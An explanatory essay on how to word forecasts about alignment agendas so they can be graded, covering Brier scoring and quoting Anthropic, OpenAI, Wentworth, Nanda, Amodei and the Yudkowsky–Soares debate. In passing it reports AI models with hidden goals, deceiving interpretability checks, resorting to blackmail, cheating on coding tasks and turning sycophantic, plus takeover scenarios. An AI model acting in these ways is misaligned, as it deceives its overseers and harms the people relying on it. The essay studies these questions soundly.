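# Vague and unfalsifiable wording in predictions about alignment research success

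## What a prediction needs before it can be graded

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers or users intend. Researchers usually work within an agenda, a sustained line of work on one approach to that aim. In interpretability, for example, they study a neural network's internal computations to find out how it arrives at its outputs. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a catalogue of agendas, has an entry for "pragmatic interpretability", whose researchers use light tools such as probes (small classifiers that read a property off the network's internal state) to monitor models for problems like hidden goals. The entry contrasts this work with the much more ambitious goal of completely reverse-engineering a network, which is also called interpretability. Agendas also compete with one another. The *Shallow Review* counts 24 that address a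 single problem, the difficulty of specifying human values, and anyone who funds or joins one relies on a forecast of how it will turn out.

A forecast is gradable if independent judges could later agree whether it came true. Many published forecasts, in alignment research and elsewhere, fail that standard. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has run forecasting tournaments since the 1980s. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, complained that newspaper pundits make dramatic claims without giving the conditions, the time frame or the likelihood, so nobody can assess their accuracy. His tournaments require explicit probabilities for well-defined outcomes within well-defined periods. In full, a gradable forecast specifies an event, a success criterion, a deadline, conditions and a probability.

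### Repairing one sentence

The prediction "Interpretability will be crucial" meets none of the five requirements. Suppose a researcher writes it in 2026 and two colleagues try to grade it in 2030. By then, one AI company has used probes on a model before release and found a hidden goal. The company's ordinary behavioural tests had already shown hints of that goal, and a change to the training data removed it. The two colleagues could agree on all of these facts and still disagree about whether the prediction was correct.

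Before a prediction can be graded, it needs to name an event in the world, as in "Interpretability tools will reveal a hidden goal in an AI model before its developer releases it." Readers then don't have to argue about whether the writer had scientific understanding, regulation or product safety in mind. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) describes the same problem in a forecast by Stratfor, a company that sells intelligence analysis. Stratfor predicted that the crisis over Iran's nuclear programme would probably end in Tehran "backing down". After a negotiated settlement, one reader could say that Iran had backed down, another that its opponents had, and a third that everyone could claim success.

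The colleagues may still disagree about "reveal", since the behavioural tests had given a hint first. A success criterion names the observation that will settle the matter, for example, that the developer publishes a safety report stating that an interpretability tool flagged the goal before any behavioural test did, and that outside testers confirmed it. The criterion also has to rest on a source that will exist. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents draft 14,073 "proto-questions", which were clear in general but worded too loosely to resolve. Other agents added precise criteria, and 1,499 questions were left after duplicates were removed and filters for quality, ambiguity and resolvability were applied. An expert then resolved a random 100 by hand and threw out three. Two relied on sources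 that did not publish the necessary data, and a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection for the third. The researchers put their overall annulment rate at about 4%, compared with roughly 8% on Metaculus, a forecasting platform where people write the questions. Their questions concerned events due within about three months, whereas a criterion for an alignment claim has to remain usable for years and probably fails more often.

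A forecast without a deadline can come true but can't be proved false, because the writer can always say "not yet". "Obviously, a forecast without a time frame is absurd", Tetlock and Dan Gardner write in *Superforecasting* (quoted in Econlib, 2015). They do not accuse forecasters of dishonesty. When a forecast appears, its writer and readers roughly agree on the period it covers, but that shared understanding fades, so people who grade old forecasts often have to supply the date. Lehner and colleagues chose a period wherever a document lacked a clear one, and Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, inferred it from the time frame of the report. This is reasonable for an intelligence assessment that looks a year ahead, but an essay on alignment usually has no such time frame, so the writer has to state a date, such as "by 31 December 2029".

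A prediction should state the conditions it depends on. Otherwise, if it fails, the writer can claim that the agenda would have worked if it had been given a proper chance. Someone predicting the success of an interpretability agenda, for example, may have assumed that companies would let outside researchers examine the internals of their models. *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Staël von Holstein and Matheson, 1978), a guide for interviewers who turn expert judgement into numbers, advises splitting a quantity when the expert privately thinks of it as depending on another. In its example, sales of a new product depend on whether the main competitor develops a similar one, so the manual suggests assigning probabilities separately for each case. The interpretability researcher might similarly give a 70% chance of success with outside access and 20% without it. If access is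 50% likely, the overall probability is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45. A colleague could accept both the 70% and the 20% and still reach a different total, because they disagree about the chance of access rather than about interpretability.

A conditional forecast is neither right nor wrong if its condition fails, so a writer who adds enough conditions can avoid ever being graded. Lehner and colleagues excluded conditional events from their study.

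A prediction also needs a numerical probability. "Will" sounds like certainty, which few researchers would defend if pressed, and softer wording is also hard to grade. Stratfor gave an Iranian cleric "a fair chance" of entering the Assembly of Experts, and Lehner and colleagues ask whether that means 20%, 50% or 80%. Whichever way the election went, nobody could have said how good the forecast was. A number settles which probability was meant, but the event still needs a clear definition. In the intelligence reports that Mandel and Barnes studied, about 20% of the forecasts with numerical probabilities had unclear outcomes, typically because the event was not crisply defined.

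With all five parts in place, the sentence has become a good deal longer:

> If at least one leading AI developer lets outside researchers examine the internals of its newest model during 2027, there is a 70% chance that a leading developer will publish a safety report by 31 December 2029 stating that an interpretability tool flagged a hidden goal in a model before release and before any behavioural test did, and that outside testers confirmed the goal.

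It is also a much smaller claim. Interpretability could matter a great deal without ever producing such a report, and one such report would hardly make it crucial. In a later session of his class, published by Edge (2015), Tetlock concedes that tournament questions "have to be rigorously resolvable, which means they have to be micro". He proposes clusters of small questions that together bear on a large one. Here, a cluster might add questions about how often developers delay a release because of an interpretability finding, or whether testers with interpretability tools catch more planted faults than testers without them.

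### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysis, which applies probability to practical choices, has a quick check for vague wording called the clairvoyance test. In the glossary of Staël von Holstein and Matheson's manual, a quantity passes if a clairvoyant, who knows everything that will happen but cannot read the forecaster's mind, could give its value as a single number without asking for clarification. "The price of wheat in 1980" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask how much wheat, what kind, on what date, at which exchange, and whether the forecaster meant the buying or the selling price. The manual's corrected version is the Chicago Commodity Exchange's closing price on 30 June 1980 for 10,000 bushels. Even this version omits the kind of wheat, which the exchange's own rules presumably fix, and most usable criteria depend on some institution in the same way.

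"Interpretability will be crucial" clearly fails the clairvoyant test. The long version narrowly fails, because the clairvoyant would still have to ask which developers count as "leading" and whether a model that only flatters its users has a "hidden goal". The writer can answer the first question by naming three companies, but the second requires a definition or a named panel whose verdict everyone agrees to accept.

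The test does not involve probability, since a clairvoyant would already know whether the event happens. *Decision Analysis*, an overview of the field, calls it the "clarity test" and describes its purpose as making sure people know what they are talking about, whatever they go on to say about it. Two researchers who assign 10% and 90% to the same clearly worded event disagree about how likely it is, but if the wording is loose, they may only have pictured different events.

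### Four different faults

Critics often call a loose forecast "unfalsifiable" when its actual defect is milder and easier to cure. Four faults are worth keeping apart.

A forecast is ambiguous if it has several distinct meanings, and vague if it has a single meaning with no sharp boundary. Steve Ballmer, then the chief executive of Microsoft, made a forecast that was both when he predicted that the iPhone would not gain significant market share. Shortform's *The Challenge of Measuring Forecast Accuracy* sets out the readings. The iPhone had 42% of the US smartphone market, which makes the prediction look badly wrong, but 6% of the worldwide market for all mobile phones, which makes it look roughly right. Ballmer could have removed this ambiguity by adding two or three words to name the market. The word "significant" is vague. Everyone agrees that 42% is significant and 0.1% is not, but no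 fact about phones or English determines where between them significance begins. The only way to resolve this is to set a threshold, say 10%, and accept that it is somewhat arbitrary.

A vaguely worded prediction is hard to grade when the outcome is borderline. When Lehner and colleagues asked two people to judge whether outside actors had been "a major driver of violence" in Iraq between 2007 and 2009, one gave a definite answer and the other could not say.

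A forecast is untestable in principle if no observation, however late or expensive, would count against it. An example is "Interpretability will be crucial, though its influence may never show", which even someone who knew the whole future could not grade. The word "crucial" alone comes closer to this fault than it seems to, because it implies that things would have gone worse without interpretability, and even complete knowledge of the future would not reveal what would have happened otherwise. Researchers can make the comparison on a small scale by giving interpretability tools to one group of testers and withholding them from another, but they cannot do this for the whole field, which has only one history. Philosophers disagree about how far indirect evidence can make such claims testable.

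Other forecasts pass the clairvoyance test but are still of little use, because the answer comes too late or costs too much. Sandy Sillman, an atmospheric scientist and one of the top performers whom Tetlock calls superforecasters, remarked in the reader comments at Econlib that any meaningful question about climate change needs a horizon of at least ten years, too long for a four-year tournament. In alignment, the extreme case is the forecast that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, which is fairly precise, but if it came true nobody would be alive to grade it. To work around the delay, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters for *Conditional Trees*. The interviews produced 75 questions whose answers would significantly shift the interviewees' views on AI risk. Cost can be as much of an obstacle as time. A developer could in theory train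 its largest model twice, with and without help from interpretability, but hardly any developer would pay for the second run.

### Scoring the forecast

Once a forecast has a probability and a clear outcome, the usual measure of its accuracy is the Brier score. If f is the probability and o is the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), the score for one forecast is (f − o)², and the score for a set is the average. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The researcher who said 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the safety report appears and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not.

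A forecast of 0.5 scores (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 if the event happens and (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 if it does not. Some of the forecasts Mandel and Barnes collected expressed likelihood only with words like "could" or "might", and they entered each of these as 0.5 to check how such cases would affect their results. Under that rule, a writer who always says "might" scores 0.25 on every forecast, whether or not the events happen.

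The Brier score mixes two abilities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Weather forecasters are the standard example. When they give rain a 70% chance, it rains 70% of the time, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty*. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that do not. Suppose three people forecast the same ten claims about alignment agendas. Four of the first five come true, and one of the last five does.

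| Forecaster | Claims 1–5 | Claims 6–10 | Calibration index (lower is better) | Discrimination index (higher is better) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Boris | 1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Clara | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

To get the calibration index, group the forecasts by stated probability, take the squared gap between that probability and the share of events that happened, and average over all forecasts. Boris said 1 where the share was 0.8 and 0 where it was 0.2, so his index is 0.2² = 0.04. For the discrimination index, replace the stated probability with the overall share of events that happened, here 0.5. The two groups lie 0.3 away from it, and 0.3² = 0.09. Mandel and Barnes give the formula that joins the two:

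Brier score = variance of the outcomes − discrimination + calibration

The variance is the share of claims that came true times the share that didn't, here 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and it depends only on the events. Boris's score is therefore 0.25 − 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.20. He sorted the claims exactly as well as Anna did and scored worse only because he was overconfident. Clara is perfectly calibrated, since half of the claims came true, but her forecasts would be useless to someone deciding which agenda to fund.

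The baseline score that a forecaster should beat is sometimes lower than 0.25. About 29% of the questions in the set by Bosse and colleagues resolved "yes", so a forecaster who predicted 29% every time would have scored about 0.21. The best AI model they tested scored 0.134.

A single result can't show whether 70% was the right probability. Bosse and colleagues point out that it takes outcomes on many questions to tell a well-calibrated 70% from a poorly calibrated 60%. If such events really happen 70% of the time, a forecast of 0.7 beats a forecast of 0.6 by an average Brier score difference of only 0.01 per question. By a rough calculation, it takes about 340 independent questions for that lead to reach twice its standard error.

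## How forecasts about alignment agendas are worded

Alignment researchers often make forecasts in company announcements, interviews, blog posts and comment threads, where nobody asks them for a deadline or a probability. They are usually trying to do something else, such as recruit colleagues or defend a plan, and loose wording may be good enough for that. But loosely worded forecasts are hard to check later.

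About a dozen statements, roughly half of them from 2025 or later, show which details needed to grade a forecast tend to be missing. The statements were hand-picked, so they can't show how common vague wording is in the field. Estimating that would require sampling posts and papers at random and checking every claim in them against a written rule.

### Useful, crucial and undated

A real example of the prediction that interpretability will be crucial appears in a researcher's draft on an alignment forum. The draft listed reasons to keep working on techniques that, in the writer's view, could not solve the whole problem. One reason was that a better scheme, if someone found one, might still need transparency tools (roughly, interpretability), in which case today's research "will be crucial for the overall success of our schemes later". The claim is conditional on someone finding the better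 scheme, but it has no date, no probability, and no criterion for distinguishing crucial research from research that merely helped.

The claim is much weaker in context than those words suggest. The writer introduced it with "it's not crazy to imagine" and then gave the opposing argument, that researchers might find an elegant scheme that solves the same problems as a special case. The earlier work would then be wasted, as the writer thought much research on computer vision and language was once modern deep learning arrived. The opposing argument loosely describes what would prove the claim wrong. Quoting only "will be crucial" omits that condition and turns a possibility into a confident forecast.

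The same writer complained that people who work on limited techniques shift between two claims: that the research will plausibly help, and that the technique may work on weak systems but have flaws that appear only in powerful ones. Forecasts that named the system would make it harder to shift between these claims.

Hedged verbs, such as "could" and "might", weaken a claim without indicating by how much. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025), a list of open problems that the AI company's alignment team would like other people to work on, says that understanding what goes on inside a model "could be useful for expediting searches for concerning behaviors". This claim is true if the research speeds up one such search, but it isn't false if the research never speeds up any, because the team claimed only that it could.

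The team also listed questions about how to measure a model's tendency to misbehave. It conceded that many were "vague or ill-defined" but added that they "might critically bear on future deployment decisions". The reader has to guess how much importance "critically" implies and how low a probability "might" implies. Still, deployment decisions have dates, so after each release somebody could ask the company whether an answer to one of these questions had changed what it did.

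The passage on activation monitoring is closer to something outsiders could check. In this technique, developers run a probe on a model while it works, for example to flag insecure code. The team wrote that the technique needs more research before it is reliable enough for production systems. A prediction that Anthropic would announce using it in production by a given date would be easy to grade, but the team didn't make one. The team had asked its members to describe problems they thought important and called the result a "tasting menu", so few readers would expect calibrated forecasts from it.

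### Failure without a test

Pessimists use firmer verbs. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) said that "our current alignment techniques will not scale to superintelligence". Its main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers they rate highly. OpenAI reasoned that people can't reliably judge the work of a system much smarter than they are. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, told Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that RLHF "just won't scale", and called this a widely shared belief. A 2023 essay urging machine-learning researchers to join the field criticized work on techniques that "predictably fail to work for superhuman systems".

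All three statements are conditional on superhuman systems existing, and none has a deadline. "Will not" and "predictably" sound like near-certainty, but the essayist wrote further down that RLHF "probably predictably won't scale". Someone coding the forecast's confidence would have to choose between "probably" and "predictably".

The criterion for failure is also missing. A technique might fail by letting through one lie in a million answers, or by letting a model seize control of a data centre. It might also work but cost so much that no company uses it.

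The forecast is also ambiguous about which technique would have failed. In the interview with Filan, Leike described scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge difficult work, as a "natural continuation" of RLHF. Suppose that in 2030 a developer aligns a superhuman system by collecting human ratings, with AI assistants pointing out mistakes to the raters. Leike could fairly say that plain RLHF had failed and been replaced, while a critic could answer that RLHF had scaled after a modification. To prevent this dispute, the forecast would have to state how much help the raters may have before the method counts as a new one.

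A reader wrote "I think this won't work" in a comment on *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), the latest of alignment researcher John Wentworth's yearly reports on his own agenda. Wentworth wants to clear up basic confusions about agency and abstraction, use the results to build interpretability tools that keep working on new systems, and then find a suitable target among an AI's internal concepts and point the AI at it. The reader's sentence contains no deadline, no probability and no definition of "work". It also leaves out the condition that somebody carries the plan through.

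The reader gives a reason that is more specific than the verdict. Concepts such as love and humour may be natural for human minds but much less natural for AI systems, so AI systems may not contain the concepts the plan targets. Researchers could look for these concepts in existing models, and a forecast of the results would be easier to grade than a forecast about the whole plan.

Wentworth and the commenter in the same exchange could settle little because they had no agreed measure of progress. Wentworth calls his main mathematical result, natural latents, "a major foothold". It describes information that many parts of a system carry redundantly, as every small region of a gas carries roughly the same information about the gas's energy. The commenter did not think it looked like "much progress", but admitted to not having followed the work closely since the summer of 2024. Neither had said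 in advance what a major result would let researchers do.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, came closer to stating a criterion in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He was replying to an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and to a wider belief, which Nanda had once shared, that interpretability could provide highly reliable safeguards against deceptive AI. Nanda predicted that "we will likely not reach high reliability". In a footnote, he suggested that high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, but added that the exact definition was not key to his argument.

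The figure is precise, but confirming it would take a lot of evidence. If a safeguard fails once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of seeing no failure in 3,000 independent attempts is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a developer would need roughly 3,000 trials without a failure to be fairly confident that the failure rate was below 0.1%, and the trials would have to resemble the real danger.

Nanda gave no deadline. His forecast assumes the field stays on its current trajectory, without a major paradigm shift or a substantial breakthrough, and he did not feel able to reason about large numbers of AI systems doing the research. It is reasonable to be unsure about these possibilities, but they are also the most likely ways for the forecast to turn out wrong. If a breakthrough made interpretability highly reliable in 2029, that would not refute the forecast, because the forecast assumed no such breakthrough.

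How confident he seems depends on how far someone reads. He writes an unqualified "will not" in the title, "likely" in the summary, and "I'm not that confident here" in a later caveat. He also thinks interpretability "has the potential to add a lot of value", which is as hard to grade as Anthropic's "could be useful". The wording of a claim that a method won't be enough is a separate issue from whether any result could refute it.

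### Dated, but without a sharp criterion

In his first report, *The Plan* (2021), Wentworth expected alignment research to go through a "phase transition in the next ~5 years". The field would move from "basically-preparadigmatic", with researchers unsure even which questions to ask, to "basically-paradigmatic", with a general roadmap and set of tools. In *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022) he restated the window as "5 (now 4) years", which puts the deadline around the end of 2026, though the "~" allows for a few months either way.

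Wentworth based the estimate on the current rate of progress, judged by eye, and a gut feeling about how close the field was. The forecast is hard to grade because "basically" is vague and it is unclear whose roadmap counts. A grader could read the 24 agendas that the *Shallow Review* lists for a single problem as a rich set of tools, or as proof that the field has no common plan. Wentworth also gave a fallback forecast that "at the very least" he would have a workable paradigm himself, though he was less sure that others would adopt it. A survey of researchers could help settle the original forecast, but the fallback depends largely on Wentworth's opinion of his own work.

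He gave the whole plan "better than a 50/50 chance" of working in time, meaning before artificial general intelligence (AGI) kills everyone. This is a lower bound, so both 51% and 95% fit it. If the plan works, a 51% forecast gets a Brier score of about 0.24 and a 95% forecast gets 0.0025. If it fails, the scores are about 0.26 and 0.90.

The plan behind that number has also changed. In 2021 its second step was to build an AI that correctly learns human values and optimizes for them. By the 2022 update, Wentworth no longer treated this as the primary target and wanted to find out by experiment which targets an AI's internal concepts can express. Researchers should revise their plans in light of new evidence, but a probability has to refer to a fixed event, and "The Plan will work" now describes a different event than it did in 2021.

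The 2022 update also includes Wentworth's "40% confidence guess" that within one to two years the field would converge "toward primarily working on decoding the internal language of neural nets". He gave an event, a deadline and a probability in some form, but no way to measure "primarily". It might mean more than half of the researchers, of the papers or of the money, and these could give different answers. "Converge toward" is even looser, since a field that went from 10% to 15% would have moved in that direction. At 40%, Wentworth thought convergence within the period was less likely than not, so anyone who remembers only that he "predicted convergence" is mistaken about which outcome he thought more likely.

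In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published on 24 April 2025, Amodei hoped that interpretability would become a "sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI". He wrote that, on the field's current trajectory, he "would bet strongly" on it reaching that point "within 5-10 years".

This forecast has an event, a condition and a verbal probability, but its deadline is a range. If the scan first works in 2033, the forecast fails under an April 2030 deadline but succeeds under an April 2035 one. Splitting it into two bets, with a probability for each date, would remove the problem. "Very advanced" is also ambiguous, because a system that seemed very advanced in 2025 may be ordinary ten years later. If a tool diagnosed the older system perfectly and the newer one badly, people could still dispute who won the bet.

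Amodei and Nanda could both be right about whether interpretability will be reliable, even though they appear to disagree. Suppose a tool consistently finds 80% of the serious flaws in the best models of 2032. Many doctors would call a scan with that detection rate reliable enough to use, but 80% is far short of 99.9%. They were also partly discussing different systems. Nanda's doubts were about superintelligence, and he argued that methods which fail there could still make earlier, less powerful systems significantly safer.

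Even an expert can read a stronger claim into loose wording than the writer made. Nanda's post originally argued against the view that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception. After a closer reading, he added a correction acknowledging that Amodei had not explicitly claimed this.

### Goals and forecasts

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, whereas a goal is something a person or team tries to achieve. A team can sensibly pursue a goal it has a 20% chance of achieving, and failure wouldn't show that its judgement was wrong. If the team had forecast success at 90%, the same failure would be evidence against its judgement.

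Amodei's essay contains both a forecast and a goal. He bets on 5 to 10 years, with 2030 as the earliest date, and says Anthropic has "a goal" of getting to the point where interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Unless the 2027 goal describes a much smaller achievement, the company is aiming at a date well before the period its chief executive was willing to bet on. That makes sense for a goal, but a forecast of 2027 would be hard to reconcile with his bet.

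The goal is also vaguely worded. "By 2027" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. As of October 2026, the first reading leaves less than three months. "Most model problems" is a share of an unknown total, because nobody has a list of all the problems in a model, and the tool is supposed to find the undiscovered ones.

Amodei's essay also describes an experiment that suggests a way to avoid this problem. One team deliberately put a flaw into a model, several other teams tried to find it, and some of the successful ones used interpretability tools. The number of planted flaws is known, so "most" has a clear meaning. But the result would only cover flaws that people thought of planting.

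OpenAI's 2023 announcement also set a goal with a clear deadline, to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". Leike told Filan that this meant by mid-2027. OpenAI added that it was "not guaranteed to succeed" but was "optimistic that a focused, concerted effort can solve this problem". The statement of optimism is the forecast, and it has no number or date of its own.

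According to a footnote by OpenAI, solving the problem includes convincing "the machine learning and safety community that it has been solved". OpenAI names the judges here, but not how many of them have to agree or how anyone would ask them. The criterion also measures the community's belief, and the community might accept a solution that doesn't work or reject one that does.

Leike explained that the criterion went no further because he didn't know what a solution for superintelligence would look like, and he told Filan, "I don't think anyone does". He was more definite about the intermediate aim, which was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level and have it work on the rest of the problem. He wanted this system to take over 99% or 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research. If people then do one task in 100 or one in 1,000, and the machine's share takes no time,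 the same staff can produce 100 or 1,000 times as much.

To grade these percentages, someone would first have to list the tasks and decide whether to count them by number or by hours. The list also changes as the work proceeds, since Leike expected people to focus increasingly on whatever the machine could not yet do. He separated engineering tasks, such as running experiments, from harder ones, such as deciding which experiments would improve scalable oversight. A system could automate nearly all the hours spent on engineering but very little of the harder work.

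In some fields the line between a plan and a prediction is less clear. In *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets*, Wentworth compares a student who wants to become a doctor with an engineer who wanted to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940. The student knows the steps and can treat the plan as a list of things to make happen. The engineer could not, because nobody knew the steps and the first concrete attempts failed. Wentworth thinks a plan for a problem people don't yet understand is better treated as a prediction. If he is right, an alignment roadmap contains forecasts, at least about which obstacles will matter, and readers may ask for probabilities on them.

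His own wording shows how easily a writer can blur expectation and hope. In *The Plan* he used the phrase "actually expect/hope" for his forecast that he would have efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions ready to demonstrate in the first half of the next year, and that engineers would then apply them to interpretability. In the 2022 update he dropped "expect" and wrote that he "was hoping" to have such algorithms by then and that this "basically didn't happen". He probably did not intend to mislead, since he reported the failure himself. He could grade the original statement easily because it was narrow and had a date, but he could hardly have done the same for the five-year forecast in the same post.

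Goals and forecasts also change when other people retell them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* (2023), the new team "expects to" align superintelligence step by step and solve the core technical challenges in four years. OpenAI had called this a goal and warned that it might fail. Gülen's *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* (2025) kept the word "goal" but described it as Anthropic detecting most model problems, whereas Amodei had written that interpretability would detect them. Anthropic could therefore meet the retold goal by finding the problems with ordinary behavioural tests.

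The Federation of American Scientists' policy paper *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* cites Amodei's essay for the claim that AI companies project it "could take 5–10 years to reliably understand model internals". A coder who worked from this paper would grade a forecast that Amodei never made. The paper attributes one executive's view to several companies, weakens his strong bet to "could", and replaces diagnosing problems with understanding internals, which is arguably harder. Amodei was betting that the wait would be no longer than 5 to 10 years, whereas the paper presents those years as a delay and contrasts them with human-level AI possibly arriving by 2027. He expressed the same worry in the next paragraph of his essay, but the bet itself was optimistic.

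### Expectations recalled afterwards

Some forecasts are made public only after the event. A researcher who wrote about alignment between 2014 and 2020 later recalled in a forum comment, "By 2017 I expected RLHF to work pretty well with language models". The researcher added that this expectation had shaped research choices and discussions inside OpenAI but had not appeared clearly in public writing. The comment was part of an argument about whether alignment researchers had mispredicted the course of AI, and the researcher concluded that alignment researchers came out "looking somewhat better" than others in the field.

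The recollection may well be accurate, and others could check it. Former colleagues could confirm the discussions, and old messages or planning documents might settle the matter. The choice of research is weaker evidence because, when success would be valuable enough, people also work on methods they expect to fail.

Even an honest recollection can't replace a recorded forecast. "Pretty well" might have meant a 60% chance or a 95% one, and nobody now knows which tasks or model size the researcher had in mind. Readers also can't see the expectations that the researcher has forgotten. Someone who privately expected ten things in 2017 and remembers only the four that happened will appear to have an excellent record. People also tend to overestimate how firmly they expected an outcome once they know it happened.

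The same comment mentions better evidence. In autumn 2018 the researcher wrote down several forecasts and shared them with others, then looked them up before replying. One gave a 7.5% chance that a particular kind of training with short tasks and human feedback would produce transformative AI by 2028. Another gave a 7.5% chance that models would be clever enough by then but that engineering difficulties would delay their effects. Hindsight can't alter those numbers if the 2018 document still exists and the people who received it can vouch for it, although the researcher still chose which of the old forecasts to mention.

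The researcher also admitted a mistake, having expected reinforcement learning over long tasks to matter more than it had by then. Admissions like this are more credible than claims of success, since the writer gains less from them. But about a year later, after developers released reasoning models, which they train by reinforcement learning to work through long problems, another forum member suggested that the researcher had not been so wrong. The original expectation had no deadline, so nobody could say when to judge it.

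In the 2022 update, Wentworth disclosed that a year earlier he had "privately estimated" that his plan would take around eight years, about three for the core theory and five to make it work in practice. Readers have only his word that he made this estimate in 2021, but he published it before the outcome was known, with seven years left. It can be checked around the end of 2029.

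## Whether "this will not be enough" can be tested

A date and a probability make a forecast easier to grade, but they don't determine what evidence could count against it. The claim that RLHF won't scale to superhuman systems and the claim that interpretability will help are hard to test for different reasons, even if both are stated carefully.

### Not enough, helpful, crucial

The forecast "RLHF will not be enough to make superhuman AI systems safe" could be refuted only by superhuman systems that developers trained with RLHF and that stay safe. Nobody can observe this before such systems exist, and by then developers will have already made the decision they wanted the forecast for, which is what methods to use. If the forecast is right, the evidence that confirms it may be a disaster caused by one of these systems.

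Even a long run of good behaviour may not persuade a critic who suspects that a system is hiding its aims. A commenter on *AI as a science and three obstacles to alignment strategies* reported often hearing that "prosaic alignment work isn't real alignment", because it doesn't get the AI to care about the right things. (Prosaic alignment is work on roughly the kinds of AI system that already exist.) The commenter asked what it would mean for that claim to be true or false. A critic could answer by naming evidence other than behaviour, such as a pattern inside the network that distinguishes caring from pretending to care. Without such an answer, the claim is untestable in principle, because no success could count against it.

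A forecaster can make "not enough" easier to test by stating where the method will fail. In one forum debate, a participant asked a pessimist to predict when RLHF would fail, and ruled out "at superintelligence" as too vague. The failure point matters because if RLHF works slightly past human level, people could use aligned AI systems of that level to help align the next ones. The pessimist expected RLHF to fail in opaque systems that strongly pursue goals on their own and are highly aware of their situation. He did not expect the failure to come from systems following instructions too literally. His answer has no date, but testers can roughly measure goal pursuit and situational awareness, and check whether RLHF fails as models gain more of both.

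"Interpretability will help" has the opposite problem. A single useful case, however small, makes it true, but showing that it is false would require checking every present and future use of interpretability in AI research. Specifying a minimum effect fixes this. For example, "Interpretability tools will raise the share of planted flaws that testers find by at least ten percentage points" could be shown to be false.

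"Crucial" is harder to test, because it compares what happens with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose Anna thinks interpretability is crucial, and gives the field a 60% chance of success with it and 20% without it. Boris thinks it hardly matters, and gives 60% and 55%. If the field pursues interpretability, both get the same Brier score whatever happens, because only their 60% forecasts can be graded and they disagree only about what would have happened without it.

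It also isn't obvious what would have happened in that other history. The people who now work on interpretability would have worked on something else, and might have found a substitute. And if interpretability and behavioural tests both detect the same hidden goal, removing just one of them changes nothing, so neither was crucial by this standard, even though losing both would have been a disaster.

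### The charge against the pessimists

The broadest "not enough" claim covers every current method. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI systems trained with anything like today's methods will develop preferences very different from human ones. They argue that such systems, once more powerful than people, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

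Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that this theory has no evidence behind it. The three have a stake in the answer because they founded the AI company Mechanize, and they note that their critics think its work will destroy the world. They ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that makes testable predictions about systems that precede superintelligence, and agree that it would be unreasonable to ask them to produce an unfriendly superintelligence. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems.

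The book's forecast can be tested in principle, since it would be false if somebody built a superintelligence by current methods and everyone lived. The complaint that it is "functionally" unfalsifiable means that nothing people can observe beforehand would count for or against it.

This is hard to reconcile with another argument in the same essay. Barnett and colleagues say the theory "would most naturally predict" that people would catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, which rarely, if ever, happens. If the theory does predict that, it is testable, and the evidence so far counts against it. Yudkowsky and Soares also treat present behaviour as evidence. In an online appendix, they list six kinds of episode that they say are just what one would expect if AI systems have alien drives. These include a model that resorted to blackmail, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks and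 a chatbot that became extremely sycophantic after an update. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of these are very human failings.

The two complaints are consistent only if the theory was too loosely worded to test. Barnett and colleagues go on to argue roughly this, saying that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee how easily developers would get language models to behave in a friendly way, and then claimed that their theory had always been compatible with it. Yudkowsky and Soares could have avoided this vagueness by predicting how often a given kind of model would cheat or deceive. Readers could then have compared the prediction with the results, without having to argue over whether a model's blackmail is human or alien behavior.

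Yudkowsky and Soares discount friendly behaviour because developers trained the chatbot until it behaved that way. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office wants to poison everyone. But a poisoner would bring cookies too, and people eat them because they already believe that very few coworkers are poisoners. The two sides disagree about how common dangerous aims would be among powerful AI systems, and a friendly conversation is weak evidence about that if a dangerous system would be just as friendly.

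They also disagree about whether there will be a warning. In the book, a gap separates "before", when AI is too weak to kill everyone, from "after", when it could. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work after it on the first try. Barnett and colleagues see a continuum, and give the example of Microsoft, which would be hard to shut off but can't easily take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle range, where developers can observe problems and correct them. This view does yield the prediction that earlier systems will have serious but survivable failures of control, and that the fixes will keep working as the systems get stronger.

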